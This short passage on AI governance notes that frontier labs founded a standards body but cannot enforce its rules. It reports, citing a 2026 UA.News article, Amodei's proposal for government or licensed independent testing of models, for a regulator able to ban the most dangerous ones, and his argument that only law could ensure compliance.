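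Being at the frontier has helped Google, OpenAI and Anthropic start a standards body and would help them write its rules, but it doesn't let them make anyone else follow those rules. Amodei seems to accept this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November he proposed that government agencies or licensed independent organisations test models and that a regulator be able to ban the most dangerous ones. He argued that only a law could get most companies to comply.
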